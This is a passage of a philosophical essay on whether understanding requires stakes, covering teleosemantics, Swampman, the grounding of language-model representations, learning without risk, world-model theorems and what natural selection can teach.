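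Dennett has two objections to Dretske's account, the first of which he takes from Jerry Fodor. Dretske holds that a state can be mistaken only after the learning period has fixed its meaning, but learning rarely stops at a definite moment. The second objection is that if trial and error during one life can give a state a function, trial and error over the history of a species should be able to do the same for an innate state.

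The second objection seems right about content. But the jay can correct its learned aversion much faster than natural selection can correct an inborn one. If butterflies with those markings became harmless, a jay that tried one again could find out and change its behaviour the same day, while natural selection would need many generations to remove an inborn aversion. Dretske may have been wrong to make learning a condition of meaning, but he may still have noticed something that matters for understanding, which is whether an animal's behaviour can change when the reasons for it change.

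### Whether anything has to die

Neither account requires death. Selection requires only that some variants leave more copies than others. Suppose that every animal in a population lives for exactly one year, that offspring inherit their parent's variant, and that animals with one variant leave three offspring each while the others leave two. If 1 per cent of the population has the more successful variant at the start, about 37 per cent will have it after ten generations and 97 per cent after twenty, although no animal dies for lack of it.

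Learning doesn't require failures to leave fewer copies. The jay survived its mistake, though it had a felt stake because the mistake made it feel sick. Learning doesn't have to benefit the learner either. Hungry rats will learn to run a maze for saccharin, which doesn't feed them. The running persists because of what it leads to, and on Dretske's account that is enough to give the states that cause it a function.

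Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, has argued that for something to have a function, it is enough that it persisted longer than its rivals because of what it does. In a developing brain, for example, active connections between neurons tend to survive while idle ones wither. Garson also requires the items to belong to a population in which the success of some affects the chances of others, as it does among these connections. This is his answer to the objection that a hard pebble also outlasts a soft one, though its hardness isn't *for* anything. Pebbles mostly don't affect one another's chances.

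On this view, selection in which failure meant death is one of several ways to acquire functions, and training pressure may be another. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an essay on an internet forum, notes that one could trace a language model's purposes back to evolution, because gradient descent optimised the model, a person optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised the person. But it says the theory doesn't need to include that ancestry, and it is hard to see what the ancestry would add. A more serious objection is that gradient descent may not select anything, since it adjusts one set of parameters rather than picking among rival copies. But it adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the error, so the resulting states exist because of what they do, which is the part of selection that teleosemantics requires.

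### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to go on writing philosophy. Davidson held that the copy did not recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and that it had no thoughts.

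Suppose this Swampman walks into a kitchen where a pan of oil is on fire. It moves a child away, turns off the gas, and explains that throwing water on the pan would spray burning oil around the room. It seems to have every ability on Hills's list. Fire would damage its skin, and if its nerves work like Davidson's, the burn would hurt. Swampman therefore has present stakes, and probably felt ones, but no past ones. It has no ancestors who could have died in fires, and it has never learned anything. On a strict version of teleosemantics, nothing in its head has a function, so nothing there is about fire, and Swampman cannot understand why fire is dangerous.

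Many people find this absurd. Millikan answers in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that there are no swampmen, and borrows a comparison from Dennett to explain why that matters. Magnets attract iron because of their internal alignment. If someone asked physicists whether an unaligned lump that attracted iron would be a magnet, they would reply that finding one would give them more important things to worry about than what to call it. Similarly, Millikan thinks that rational creatures are products of selection, and that a theory of them doesn't need to cover miracles.

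This protects teleosemantics as a scientific theory of the creatures that exist. It is less help to anyone who holds that a history of selection is part of what understanding is, because that claim covers possible cases too. Millikan also argues that anyone who knew that an accident had produced some apparently rational behaviour would be foolish to expect it to continue. That is true of a lucky streak, but a doctor who scanned Swampman and found a normal human brain would have an excellent reason to expect sensible behaviour to continue.

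According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Nicholas Shea accepts part of the counterintuitive result by granting that a newly formed Swampman would have no settled content at first. But Shea holds that functions need not come from biological evolution alone. Swampman can begin learning at once, so after a few days of cooking and occasionally burning its fingers, it would have states about fire despite having no ancestors. This is still strange, because Swampman can explain the danger of burning oil just as well on its first day as at the end of the week.

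Other philosophers avoid the problem by basing a part's function on what it does now. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno hold that a heart is for pumping because pumping helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart. Swampman's heart then has a function from its first beat, and fire is bad for Swampman from the start, much as it would be under Di Paolo's norms of viability. This view doesn't easily explain parts that do nothing for their owner's survival. A Pacific salmon stops feeding, swims upriver, spawns and dies. Its reproductive organs have a function, but they don't keep the salmon alive. Defenders can reply that the organs maintain a cycle longer than one fish's life, but this loses the view's advantage in the Swampman case, that function depends only on the individual's present condition.

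A chatbot is nearly Swampman's opposite, since it has a long history of training but, as far as anyone can tell, does nothing to keep itself in existence. Someone who thinks history is what counts will more readily credit the chatbot than Swampman with thoughts about fire.

### Dennett's survival robot

Suppose someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and must sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. Nobody can be relied on to look after the capsule for four centuries, so the sleeper builds a robot to carry it, find energy and avoid danger. The sleeper can't foresee everything, so the robot must make its own plans. It may have to form alliances with other robots when fuel is scarce. It may start projects that last a hundred years, and another robot may even persuade it to abandon its mission.

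Dennett uses this story against philosophers who think that a machine's states are about things only in a borrowed sense, as encyclopedia entries are. They would say that even this robot has no purposes except the sleeper's. In reply, Dennett cites Richard Dawkins's description of all organisms, including people, as survival machines for their genes. He argues that if the robot's purposes don't count because they derive from the sleeper's, then human purposes don't count either, because they derive from natural selection.

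Unlike genes, however, the sleeper has real intentions, and Dennett asks how literal purposes could come from metaphorical ones. He answers that natural selection is sensitive to reasons without representing them. It favoured hearts because they pumped, and nobody needed to have that reason in mind.

This answer has an awkward consequence, which Dennett accepts and illustrates with a vending machine that detects American quarters. For some years the United States mint struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock, and the machine can't distinguish the two coins. If a bottling company in Panama chooses the machine to detect quarter-balboas, an American quarter now counts as a slug, and the internal state that used to register it correctly registers it in error, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that human thoughts are like this in principle, so that where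 two interpretations fit equally well, no deeper fact decides between them. Millikan doubts that the problem is so widespread. She grants that what selection favoured can be vague in places, but thinks that most of it is fairly definite.

Dennett's robot undermines one argument that understanding requires stakes of one's own, gnowgi's contrast between an organism's norms and objectives that somebody else imposed. A purpose can come from elsewhere and still belong to the one who has it. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar without regard to their happiness, but the taste is still theirs. The robot is a poor model for a chatbot, though, because it has a lot to lose. It must find energy or stop, and its rivals could wreck it. If the argument works, a machine's stakes could be as much its own as a person's are, but this doesn't settle whether a machine with no stakes could understand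 anything.

### Tying a language model to the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics to systems that lack most of the robot's needs. A language model represents words as vectors, long lists of numbers, which many models have learned from text alone. The problem is how any of these numbers could be about berries rather than just the word "berry".

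Their solution has two conditions. A state must carry information about the thing it represents, and it must have been selected because it carried that information. They argue that the first condition is met because people who write about berries have dealt with berries, so the text carries information about the fruit. This link is indirect, but most people have only heard or read about enriched uranium, and they can still think about it.

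The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word seems to be a job entirely within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore appeal mainly to later training. In the method they discuss, human raters rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the first model so that its answers score well. This process preserves states that help the first model give true answers, and which answers are true depends on the world. Once a state has the job of representing berries correctly, a false answer about a berry is a misrepresentation, whether or not any reader notices.

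They suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where a model may have to track the board position to predict the next legal move. They also argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. Applying the Swampman case to their own theory, they say that a model whose parameters matched a trained model's by luck would represent nothing, though a little training would soon begin to change that.

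Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, starts from structural correspondence instead of selection. Researchers have found that the similarities among some models' internal states for colour words partly match the similarities among the colours. Williams argues that such a match isn't enough to make the states about colours, because matches of this kind are too easy to find. The match must also explain the model's success at some task, and it isn't obvious that the task of a system that only receives and produces text concerns colours.

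A 2026 conference paper, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, argues that current models have trouble meeting the selection condition. On its account, a model trained only to predict text represents which words occur together, and further training redirects it towards what people believe. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory uses an account in Millikan's style to reach a conclusion similar to the first of these claims, that the vectors produced by one method of turning words into vectors describe the contexts in which the words appear.

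The point about belief is strong. Suppose that all the raters think boiling makes death cap mushrooms safe to eat, which it does not. Training would then reward the model for repeating the mistake and penalise it for telling the truth. Selection kept the frog's cells because they helped it get food, whereas this training keeps whatever wins the raters' approval, and truth helps only as far as the raters know it. Developers also do some training that avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as rewarding code that passes automated tests. But no such test is available for most of what makes a mushroom dangerous. The same conference paper also argues that a system may not need states directed at the world to understand, so its criticism isn't meant to show that language models understand nothing.

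Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes an objection more to do with stakes. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, whereas a language model's connection to the world is second-hand and comes from the people who rate it. Cojocariu thinks words connect with the world only through an organism's own encounters with it, and that these encounters involve concern, as when a cat tracks a mouse. A child who learns the word "cat" has already met cats, and the word attaches to that history.

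This may well be how children learn, but as a criticism of teleosemantics it adds a condition that isn't in the theory. Hunger matters in teleosemantics because hungry frogs left fewer offspring, and the theory would treat the detector the same way if frogs felt nothing. Cojocariu also holds that no language-based test could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of words. If so, nothing a chatbot says could count for or against Cojocariu's view, and the case for it has to rest on what concern adds to a child's understanding of cats.

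### What a function leaves out

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand. In a later post about the paper, they say that having states with content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges, but nobody supposes that they understand edges. So even if the argument succeeds completely, it accounts for something that understanding needs and leaves open what else it needs.

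In Dennett's own example, a cuckoo chick rolls the other eggs out of the nest soon after hatching. The behaviour has a clear purpose, which is to remove competitors for food, but Dennett says the chick surely has no inkling of this. He regards the difference between the chick and a murderer who knows exactly what he is doing as a matter of degree. Even so, more selection of the same kind would only make the chick better at removing eggs. It would not by itself enable the chick to work out what else might threaten its food, or to stop if the other eggs were made of china.

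The main objection is that success may not matter to the thing that has the function. A function determines what a state is about and when it is in error, but it may be that only someone else has a reason to care about the error, as with the burglar alarm and the program that advises hikers.

A teleosemanticist can reply, much as Spivak would, that selection made animals mind what happens to them. But selection could also have produced an animal that backs away from heat and feels nothing. The state that detects fire would have the same function in that animal as in one that hates being burned.

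## The view that a model of consequences can be learned without risk

An animal that learns about fire by burning itself gets hurt, and it may die before it learns anything. Many philosophers and AI researchers think a model of consequences is worth having because a creature can use it to predict what an act would do without taking that risk. But the creature may still have to take risks to acquire the model, so it also matters where the model comes from.

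### Creatures that test their actions in their heads

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) sorts creatures into four kinds by how they come to act well. Darwinian creatures have a fixed design, and those with bad designs die out. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat those that turn out well. Dennett calls this a fine ability as long as an early mistake doesn't kill the creature. Popperian creatures try out actions in their heads first, which, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also have tools that others designed, including words, and so benefit from discoveries they could never have made alone.

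Suppose each creature comes to a frozen pond. The Darwinian creature walks onto the ice or stays off it, depending on what it inherited. The Skinnerian creature steps on, and if it survives falling through, it is less likely to do so again. The Popperian creature pictures the ice cracking and walks round. The Gregorian creature reads a sign saying the ice is thin. The Skinnerian creature has to meet the danger itself, while the Popperian and Gregorian creatures only have to imagine it or read about it.

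Dennett thinks a Popperian creature must contain a great deal of information about the world, but not a copy of it. In a copy, he jokes, the little stove in your head would be hot enough to burn the little finger you put on it. A useful model includes the information that stoves burn people, but it doesn't burn anyone itself. This is a good reply to the view that a creature can represent a harm only by undergoing it.

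Dennett's scheme works less well as a reply to the argument from selection. Popperian creatures also have ancestors, and most of these creatures have had a few accidents themselves. A cat that judges a gap too wide to jump has probably fallen before, and its brain evolved in animals that fell. The scheme shows that a creature can avoid a particular danger without having met it. It doesn't show whether a creature could do this if neither it nor its ancestors had ever met any danger.

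Popper's phrase also conflates two ways for a hypothesis to die. In science, a hypothesis dies when it turns out to be false. At the pond, the creature's prediction that it would fall through may be true, but the plan to cross dies because something in the creature makes it treat drowning as bad. In Skinnerian creatures, inborn reinforcers produced by natural selection do this, and Popperian creatures presumably use the same ones. Their model of consequences predicts that they would drown, but they reject the plan because of the reinforcers.

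### A tower that turns into a network

Dennett pictures his four kinds of creature as floors of a tower. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) adds a floor for Humean creatures, which learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. Even a worm with 302 neurons can do this, whereas learning from the good and bad results of one's own actions seems to be rarer. Godfrey-Smith also argues that the upper part isn't a tower, because different animals have developed different abilities. Bees can handle abstract relations such as "larger than" and probably find their way with something like a map, but may have no rich idea of cause. Stingrays and tortoises can imitate.

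Godfrey-Smith's second criticism is that Dennett sometimes makes it too easy to count as Popperian. Dennett includes fish because they use information about their surroundings to filter what they do. Godfrey-Smith replies that mere association would pass that test, and that a Popperian creature has to assess the consequences of an action it has not yet performed. He thinks it isn't clear that any animals besides people do this, though some mammals and birds might.

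In one of his examples, wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. A Humean creature learns to expect fruit when it is windy, but another creature realises that it could shake the branch itself. When Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle of this kind, the children worked out how to cause the effect themselves and the crows did not, although the crows could learn the task through reward. The crows' ancestors had been dying of their mistakes for as long as the children's had, so a longer history of such deaths can't by itself explain the children's ability.

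Godfrey-Smith also objects to putting social learning at the top of the tower, citing a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers. In the model, every animal in a population starts out learning by trial and error, which carries a fitness penalty. An animal that copies its neighbours does just as well without the penalty, so copiers spread. But the environment changes from time to time, and once most animals are copying one another, many copy behaviour that no longer works. Trial-and-error learners then become more common again, and the population settles at a mixture whose average fitness is no higher than before the copying began.

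Copiers do depend on somebody who checks the facts directly, which gives some support to the view that language models depend on the experience of mortal people. But copiers need the checker for fresh information, which a weather balloon can also provide even though it has nothing at stake. The model of copying includes a penalty for checking because animals usually have to give something up to do it.

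An experiment on rats suggests that animals can build a model without being rewarded. In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats in a maze once a day. Some of the rats found no food there for ten days, and wandered about making many errors. On the eleventh day they found food at the end, and by the next day they were making about as few errors as rats that had found food from the start. They had apparently been learning the layout all along, and the food gave them a reason to use it. However, the rats were living animals with plenty to lose elsewhere, and they had to walk round the maze to learn it.

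### Learning to experiment by imitation

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a learner that had only read about other people's experiments could run successful experiments of its own. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had argued that a system which only finds patterns in data cannot reason about the effects of actions. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one.

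The main experiment used small artificial systems with five variables, A to E, and random causal links between them. Raising A might raise C, which might lower E. A program acting as the expert set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and observed the effects on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best intervention. The learner was a network trained only to raise the probability it gave to the expert's actions. It never acted during training, so its training data included no results of its own choices.

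In all 1,277 arrangements of links used for training, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the main influence on E, so a network that had learned only that D is useless for raising E would fail. Lampinen and colleagues let the network carry out its own interventions on a new system, then gave it the goal of raising E, and it scored close to the best possible result.

A cruder method might have produced the same score, so they compared the network's choices with those of four simpler rules. One rule repeated whichever intervention had produced the highest E. Another repeated the intervention that had changed E the most, but reversed it if E had fallen. The other two used only correlations between E and each variable, one of them controlling for the remaining variables. These rules are often right, but they can miss the best intervention. Suppose that setting A to 4 raised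 E by 3.6, and setting D to −4 lowered it by 1.6. Both rules based on interventions would select A. But negative values in these systems shrink to a fifth of their size, so, ignoring noise, setting D to 4 would raise E by 8. The network's choices matched the expert's significantly more closely than they matched those of any of the four rules.

The network still needed to intervene at test. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the experimenting phase from both training and testing. It did somewhat better, but still poorly, when it could only observe the variables changing. Performance also depended on the variety of the training records. The network did less well on new arrangements when it was trained on 428 arrangements instead of 1,277, and it did badly when trained on 195.

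In a harder version, objects on a screen differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features determined which object earned a reward. The learner wasn't told which feature mattered, but could find out by changing an object's features. Networks learned this much better if they were also trained to predict short explanations of each result, such as that the object was correct because its shape was unique. In one set of records, the rewarded object was always unique in all three features, so the rewards alone didn't show which one mattered. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

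Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which the relevant feature was, for example, colour or shape, followed by a new game in which it was texture. Chinchilla could solve the new game only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

The experiments were small, and the graphs had no loops, although most real-world systems do. The records also included the results of the expert's interventions, so they provided much more information than Pearl's barometer readings. Lampinen and colleagues fairly point out that the data in a scientific paper remain experimental when somebody else reads them. They still expect active learning to work better in general.

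Defenders of the causal claim can usually object that a learner borrowed its knowledge from people who had something to lose. That objection is weaker against the main experiment, because the expert was a program that, like the network, had nothing to lose, although people wrote it. But the network learned how to find out what raises E, and a high E was good only because it was the goal of the task.

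The language-model test is hard to repeat cleanly on current systems, because developers train most of Chinchilla's successors partly by letting them act and scoring the results. Theorists have since studied instead what an agent must have learned if it acts well, however it was trained.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Researchers use the term "world model" for several things, including programs that generate video. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that such a model need only reproduce the properties of reality relevant to its purpose. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model narrowly, as an approximation of the probability that a given action, in a given state, leads to each possible next state. Under this definition, a world model represents only the consequences of actions.

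The theorem concerns a simple world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state and can reach every state from every other. The probabilities of moving between states given each action never change. The agent receives goals, which may be chains of sub-goals or choices between chains. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent must achieve at least a certain fraction of the best possible success rate on goals with up to *n* sub-goals.

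Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of any such agent reveal, approximately, what every action does in every state. An observer can learn this without looking inside the agent, by offering it a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose that a lever releases a ball 30 per cent of the time. The agent can turn left and then aim for at most *k* balls from ten pulls, or turn right and aim for more than *k*. If *k* is 2, a competent agent turns right, because the chance of more than two balls is about 62 per cent. If *k* is 3, it turns left, because the chance of at most three is about 65 per cent. From this switch, the observer can infer that the lever works roughly three times in ten.

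The estimate gets better as the agent does. If *p* is the true probability and the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction *δ*, the error is no more than

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

With *p* at 0.3, *δ* at 0.1 and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, this comes to about 0.07. With 10,001 sub-goals it falls to about 0.007. The result does not extend to agents that are competent only at goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

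The method also recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, even though every one of them failed completely at some goals. The model was more accurate when the agents could handle longer goals. All the agents had learned from records of random actions and their results in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions, so they had no expert to imitate.

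*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything, provided they achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. Cifuentes notes that an agent might achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had, because the goals concern what really happens and not what the agent can observe. The extension might also fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly, because the proof relies on an agent that can wander at random for an unlimited time.

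The theorem describes a world without stakes. This world has no reward function, so nothing marks one state as better than another, and nothing happens to an agent that fails. In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that the agent is good at every goal up to a certain length, so the agent would be as good at breaking the machine as at mending it. Its model would be equally accurate in both cases, and nobody could tell from the model which result anyone wanted.

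In a remark about evolution, Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal that had to get such tasks right first time, perhaps because failure could kill it, would need the competence that the theorem describes, and therefore a model. This is a plausible account of why organisms came to have models, but the need for a model comes from the competence, so training that produced the same competence with nothing at risk would require the same model. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that, although the agent's choices contain the information, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

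### The case for acting on the world

The philosopher Andy Clark thinks that a learner which cannot act is missing something more basic. In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024), he argues that brains learn to predict what they will sense as part of choosing what to do. Seeing his cat is correlated with seeing his furniture, but neither causes the other. Treading on the cat's tail does cause wailing, and sometimes a scratch. An animal that acts has to learn the difference. A language model gets only "a kind of verbal fossil trail" of what people did and what happened as a result, like somebody who has a huge library of past experiments but can't run one. Clark suggests that poking and prodding the world anchors knowledge to it, and that this later lets people truly understand a sentence about a cat and its tail.

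This is out of date as a description of what AI systems can do. Language models now run code, use tools and observe the results, often for hours at a time. Clark thought such changes might come and would help. The claim about anchoring is harder to assess. The imitation experiments partly support Clark, because the network did badly when it could not intervene. But it did badly because it lacked information about a new system. It had learned how to experiment from records alone, without first doing any experiments of its own. Clark could reply that a network which can raise E still doesn't understand anything about E, and the experiments don't rule that out.

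A 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein gives Clark's side better support. They raised kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a kind of carousel. As one kitten walked round, its movement carried a second in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens later put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The passengers did neither until they had spent a couple of days moving about freely in the light.

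David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data can take AI only so far, because many discoveries lie beyond anything people have written. They think future systems should learn mostly from their own actions, over long periods, with rewards based on measured results rather than a person's opinion of an answer. One of their examples is a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and exercise. Such rewards would answer the complaint that training on human ratings teaches a model what people believe. But the assistant would still have nothing to lose, because the user would bear the consequences of bad advice.

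According to active inference, a more radical theory, prediction and need are not separate. An organism has to stay within a small range of states, such as a body temperature near 37°C, and its brain expects to be in those states. As *Active inference goes to school* explains, a mismatch between what the brain predicts and what the senses register drives both learning and action, so a person who is cold will shiver or fetch a coat. On this theory, an organism's model always has a preference for some outcomes built into it. *The Problem of Meaning* holds that the information in a computer means something only to its users, and proposes that a similar imperative to stay within certain states could give an artificial agent a norm of its own. It also considers the objection that such an agent might only be a model of a system with norms, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent.

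The theory may well describe how animals regulate themselves, but it uses "expect" to mean both predicting a state and aiming for it. A swimmer who has fallen into a cold sea may correctly predict that her temperature will be 34°C within the hour, while her body keeps working to hold it at 37°C. A rescuer on the shore can make the same prediction, and so can a medical computer, which has no temperature it needs to maintain.

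### Testing without being hurt

An agent can act and see the result without suffering from it. Neither of Held and Hein's kittens was in danger. The walking kitten learned to avoid drops by moving about in an apparatus that had none, so it learned without falling. Clark also treats action separately from survival. He says that even an AI that could experiment would lack other things, including predictions about its own body that matter because its survival depends on them.

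Trainee pilots learn from crashing in simulators, where they are in no danger. A real crash may teach more, or fear may make people concentrate, but that would mean that stakes help, not that they are necessary. One could object that the pilots are mortal and know it, but this objection doesn't apply to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM around 1990. It learned from the wins and losses in more than a million games against itself. It became nearly as good as the best human players, and experts changed how they played some opening rolls because of it. The losses provided information that training used to improve the program, but nobody supposes that they were bad for it.

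Harm can make a learner's model of consequences less accurate. Mark Twain observed that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do it again, but will never sit on a cold one either. After the burn, the cat avoids all stoves, so it never learns that most of them are safe most of the time. A learner that could touch stoves without being hurt would have a more accurate idea of them.

Some information about consequences comes only from somebody being harmed. People know how much death cap mushroom it takes to kill a person because people have died from eating it. But others can learn the lethal dose without being poisoned, and most of what anyone knows about poisons comes from testimony.

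### Predicting an outcome and judging it

Godfrey-Smith describes an animal that is completely unable to tell good outcomes from bad ones. He argues that it could still learn that one thing follows another and usefully change the timing of its behaviour. He uses this extreme case to distinguish two kinds of learning in animals, but many computer models are much like this animal.

A program that forecasts floods might predict to the centimetre how deep the water will be in every street, hour by hour, and what would change if someone opened a sluice. Nothing in it ranks a dry street above a wet one. If its programmers added the number of people in each house, it could also predict how many would drown. That forecast would be better and much more useful to the fire brigade, but the program would represent deaths only as another quantity that varies with the water.

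The programmers could also train the program on what people say about floods. It would then predict that people will call some outcomes terrible and others merely inconvenient, which is still a prediction about what will happen. But if it could also give people's reasons, and apply them to a kind of disaster that nobody had described to it, it would be doing much of what Hills asks of someone who understands why an act matters. The theorem and the imitation experiments can't show whether a learner could get that far without stakes, because they contained nothing good or bad to understand. The same method would have produced a network that kept E low if that had been the task.

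## What an organism can learn from death

According to the argument from selection, organisms understand what their behaviour is for because failure meant death. But an animal that dies of a mistake can't use anything it learned from the mistake, and an animal that survives may not know that it did anything right. If organisms learn anything from death, they do so over generations, and what later generations inherit may fall well short of understanding.

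### From a chance dislike to an inherited one

Suppose some animals live among bushes whose berries contain a poison that none of them can taste. A copying error in one animal's genes alters a receptor on its tongue, so that the poison tastes bitter and makes it spit. The poison didn't cause the error, which could just as easily have made the animal spit out nourishing food. But this animal and the offspring that inherit its receptor don't eat the berries, while some of the others eat them and die. After enough generations, nearly every animal in the population spits out bitter food.

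None of these animals has to connect bitterness with death. The ones that died may have felt ill first, but anything they learned from that was lost when they died. The survivors spat out the berries because they tasted disgusting, and their descendants do the same, though they may never have seen a berry kill anything.

Someone who understood why bitterness mattered could also tell when it didn't. Quinine is intensely bitter, and for centuries it was the main treatment for malaria. A small child with malaria will try to spit it out, but her mother would swallow it if she were ill. They have practically the same selection history, and the medicine probably tastes foul to both of them, but the mother knows what it does because somebody told her. Selection may well have given her a brain that can use what people tell her, but that is a weaker claim than the argument's premise. It means that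 her ancestors' deaths help explain how she can learn reasons, but they aren't the source of the reasons she has learned.

### Reasons that no animal has in mind

When a fox approaches a plover's nest, the parent bird may flutter away along the ground, dragging a wing as if it were broken. The fox follows what looks like an easy meal, and once the fox is far enough from the chicks, the bird flies off.

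*In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) quotes at length a 1983 article in which Daniel Dennett spells out what a bird would have to think if it feigned a broken wing with the intent to deceive a fox. It would have to know that the fox will find its chicks unless something distracts it, that the fox will chase an adult only if it expects to catch one, and that a bird with a broken wing looks catchable. Dennett doubts that any bird thinks all this. The bird probably sees a predator and feels a sudden urge to perform the display. Even so, the display exists because it fools predators. Dennett calls this kind of reason a free-floating rationale, because it explains a trait although nothing in the animal represents it.

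*Nature's Mind* (2005) gives the example of ants, which keep their nest clean by carrying out their dead but have no concept of death or hygiene. In the 1950s, the biologist Edward O. Wilson and his colleagues found that the ants were reacting to chemicals that build up in a decaying body, such as oleic acid. When the researchers dabbed these chemicals on live ants, other ants carried them, still kicking, to the refuse pile, and did so again if they returned before cleaning themselves.

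Benzon objects that the free-floating rationale is a useless reification: Dennett has turned a way of describing something into an extra thing. In his view, there are birds, chicks, predators and a pattern in how they interact, and the rationale is an idea that observers have about the pattern. Von Bülow (2014) similarly argues in *Natural Selection and Dennett’s Stances* that crediting "Mother Nature" with beliefs does not help explain selection. Dennett defends rationales on the grounds that they support predictions. For example, we should not expect moths to have eye spots on their wings where the only predators are bats, because bats hunt by sound and a false eye would not deter them.

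A biologist could make the same prediction without mentioning reasons, because eye spots spread by startling birds and there would be no birds to startle. So the objection seems right if a rationale is meant as an additional cause. But Dennett compares rationales to centres of gravity, which aren't additional causes either, and which asteroids had before there were physicists. The two sides may therefore disagree about little more than what to call rationales. Neither side claims that the bird itself has the reason. The argument from selection requires that it does, because its second premise is that organisms understand what their behaviour is for, whereas selection guarantees only that the behaviour is for something.

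Some birds may act on more than the urge Dennett describes. In the 1980s, Carolyn Ristau had people walk near the nests of piping plovers. The birds usually displayed in a direction that would lead the person away from the nest, and often looked back as they went. They also reacted more strongly to people who had come close to the nest before than to people who had walked past at a distance. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that animals can act for their own reasons without fully general concepts, because their reasons can be tied to one kind of situation. That may be true of the plovers, but they had to learn which people were dangerous, and they did so without losing any chicks.

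Dennett thinks that a cuckoo chick and a murderer differ only in degree, and he says much the same about selection and engineers in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993). Selection can only filter. A suitable variant will spread if it happens to arise, but nothing makes it more likely to arise. Some engineers work rather like this, adopting a good design only if it happens to occur to them. Dennett thinks that all systems, including humans, only approximate following reasons, some better than others. This is reasonable, but the difference in degree is still very large between an engineer who can say why a bridge needs bracing and an ant that can't tell a live nestmate from a corpse.

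### How much information a death can supply

In a simple case, one can calculate how much selection could teach a population. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a fraction *s* of the offspring survives, and their genes alone decide which ones, each generation of selection supplies at most

log₂(1/*s*) bits.

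*Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 offspring, of which two survive. The surviving fraction, *s*, is 1/8, so the limit is 3 bits. Suppose that four genes vary, each with a good and a bad form, and that each offspring has a different combination. If only the two offspring with good forms of the first three genes survive, the 14 deaths have settled three yes-or-no questions, one for each of those genes, which accounts for the 3 bits. The fourth gene is as uncertain as before. If a flood had killed 14 offspring at random, their deaths would have settled none of these questions.

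By comparison, a program learning to recognise handwritten digits can get log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, from a single label if it considers all ten digits equally likely. This is slightly more information than the deaths of seven-eighths of a litter supply. The program learns much less from the label if it has already guessed the digit.

Recombination, the shuffling of parents' genes in sexual reproduction, can make selection much faster. The physicist David MacKay modelled a population in which the fitter half of the offspring survives each generation, for which the simple formula gives 1 bit. He found that a population relying on mutation alone gains up to about 1 bit per generation, while one with recombination can gain roughly √*G* bits, where *G* is the number of positions in the genome that affect fitness.

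Suppose *G* is 10,000 and each position is good or bad at random. The average animal has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half averages about 5,040. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genes, so their offspring vary almost as widely around the new average, and selection can raise it again. Without recombination, selection would soon use up the variation, and further improvement would depend on new mutations. MacKay assumed that each good position adds the same amount to fitness whatever the others are. In real organisms, a gene's effect often depends on other genes, as when longer wings help only a bird that also has stronger muscles. Critics therefore think his rate is far too high.

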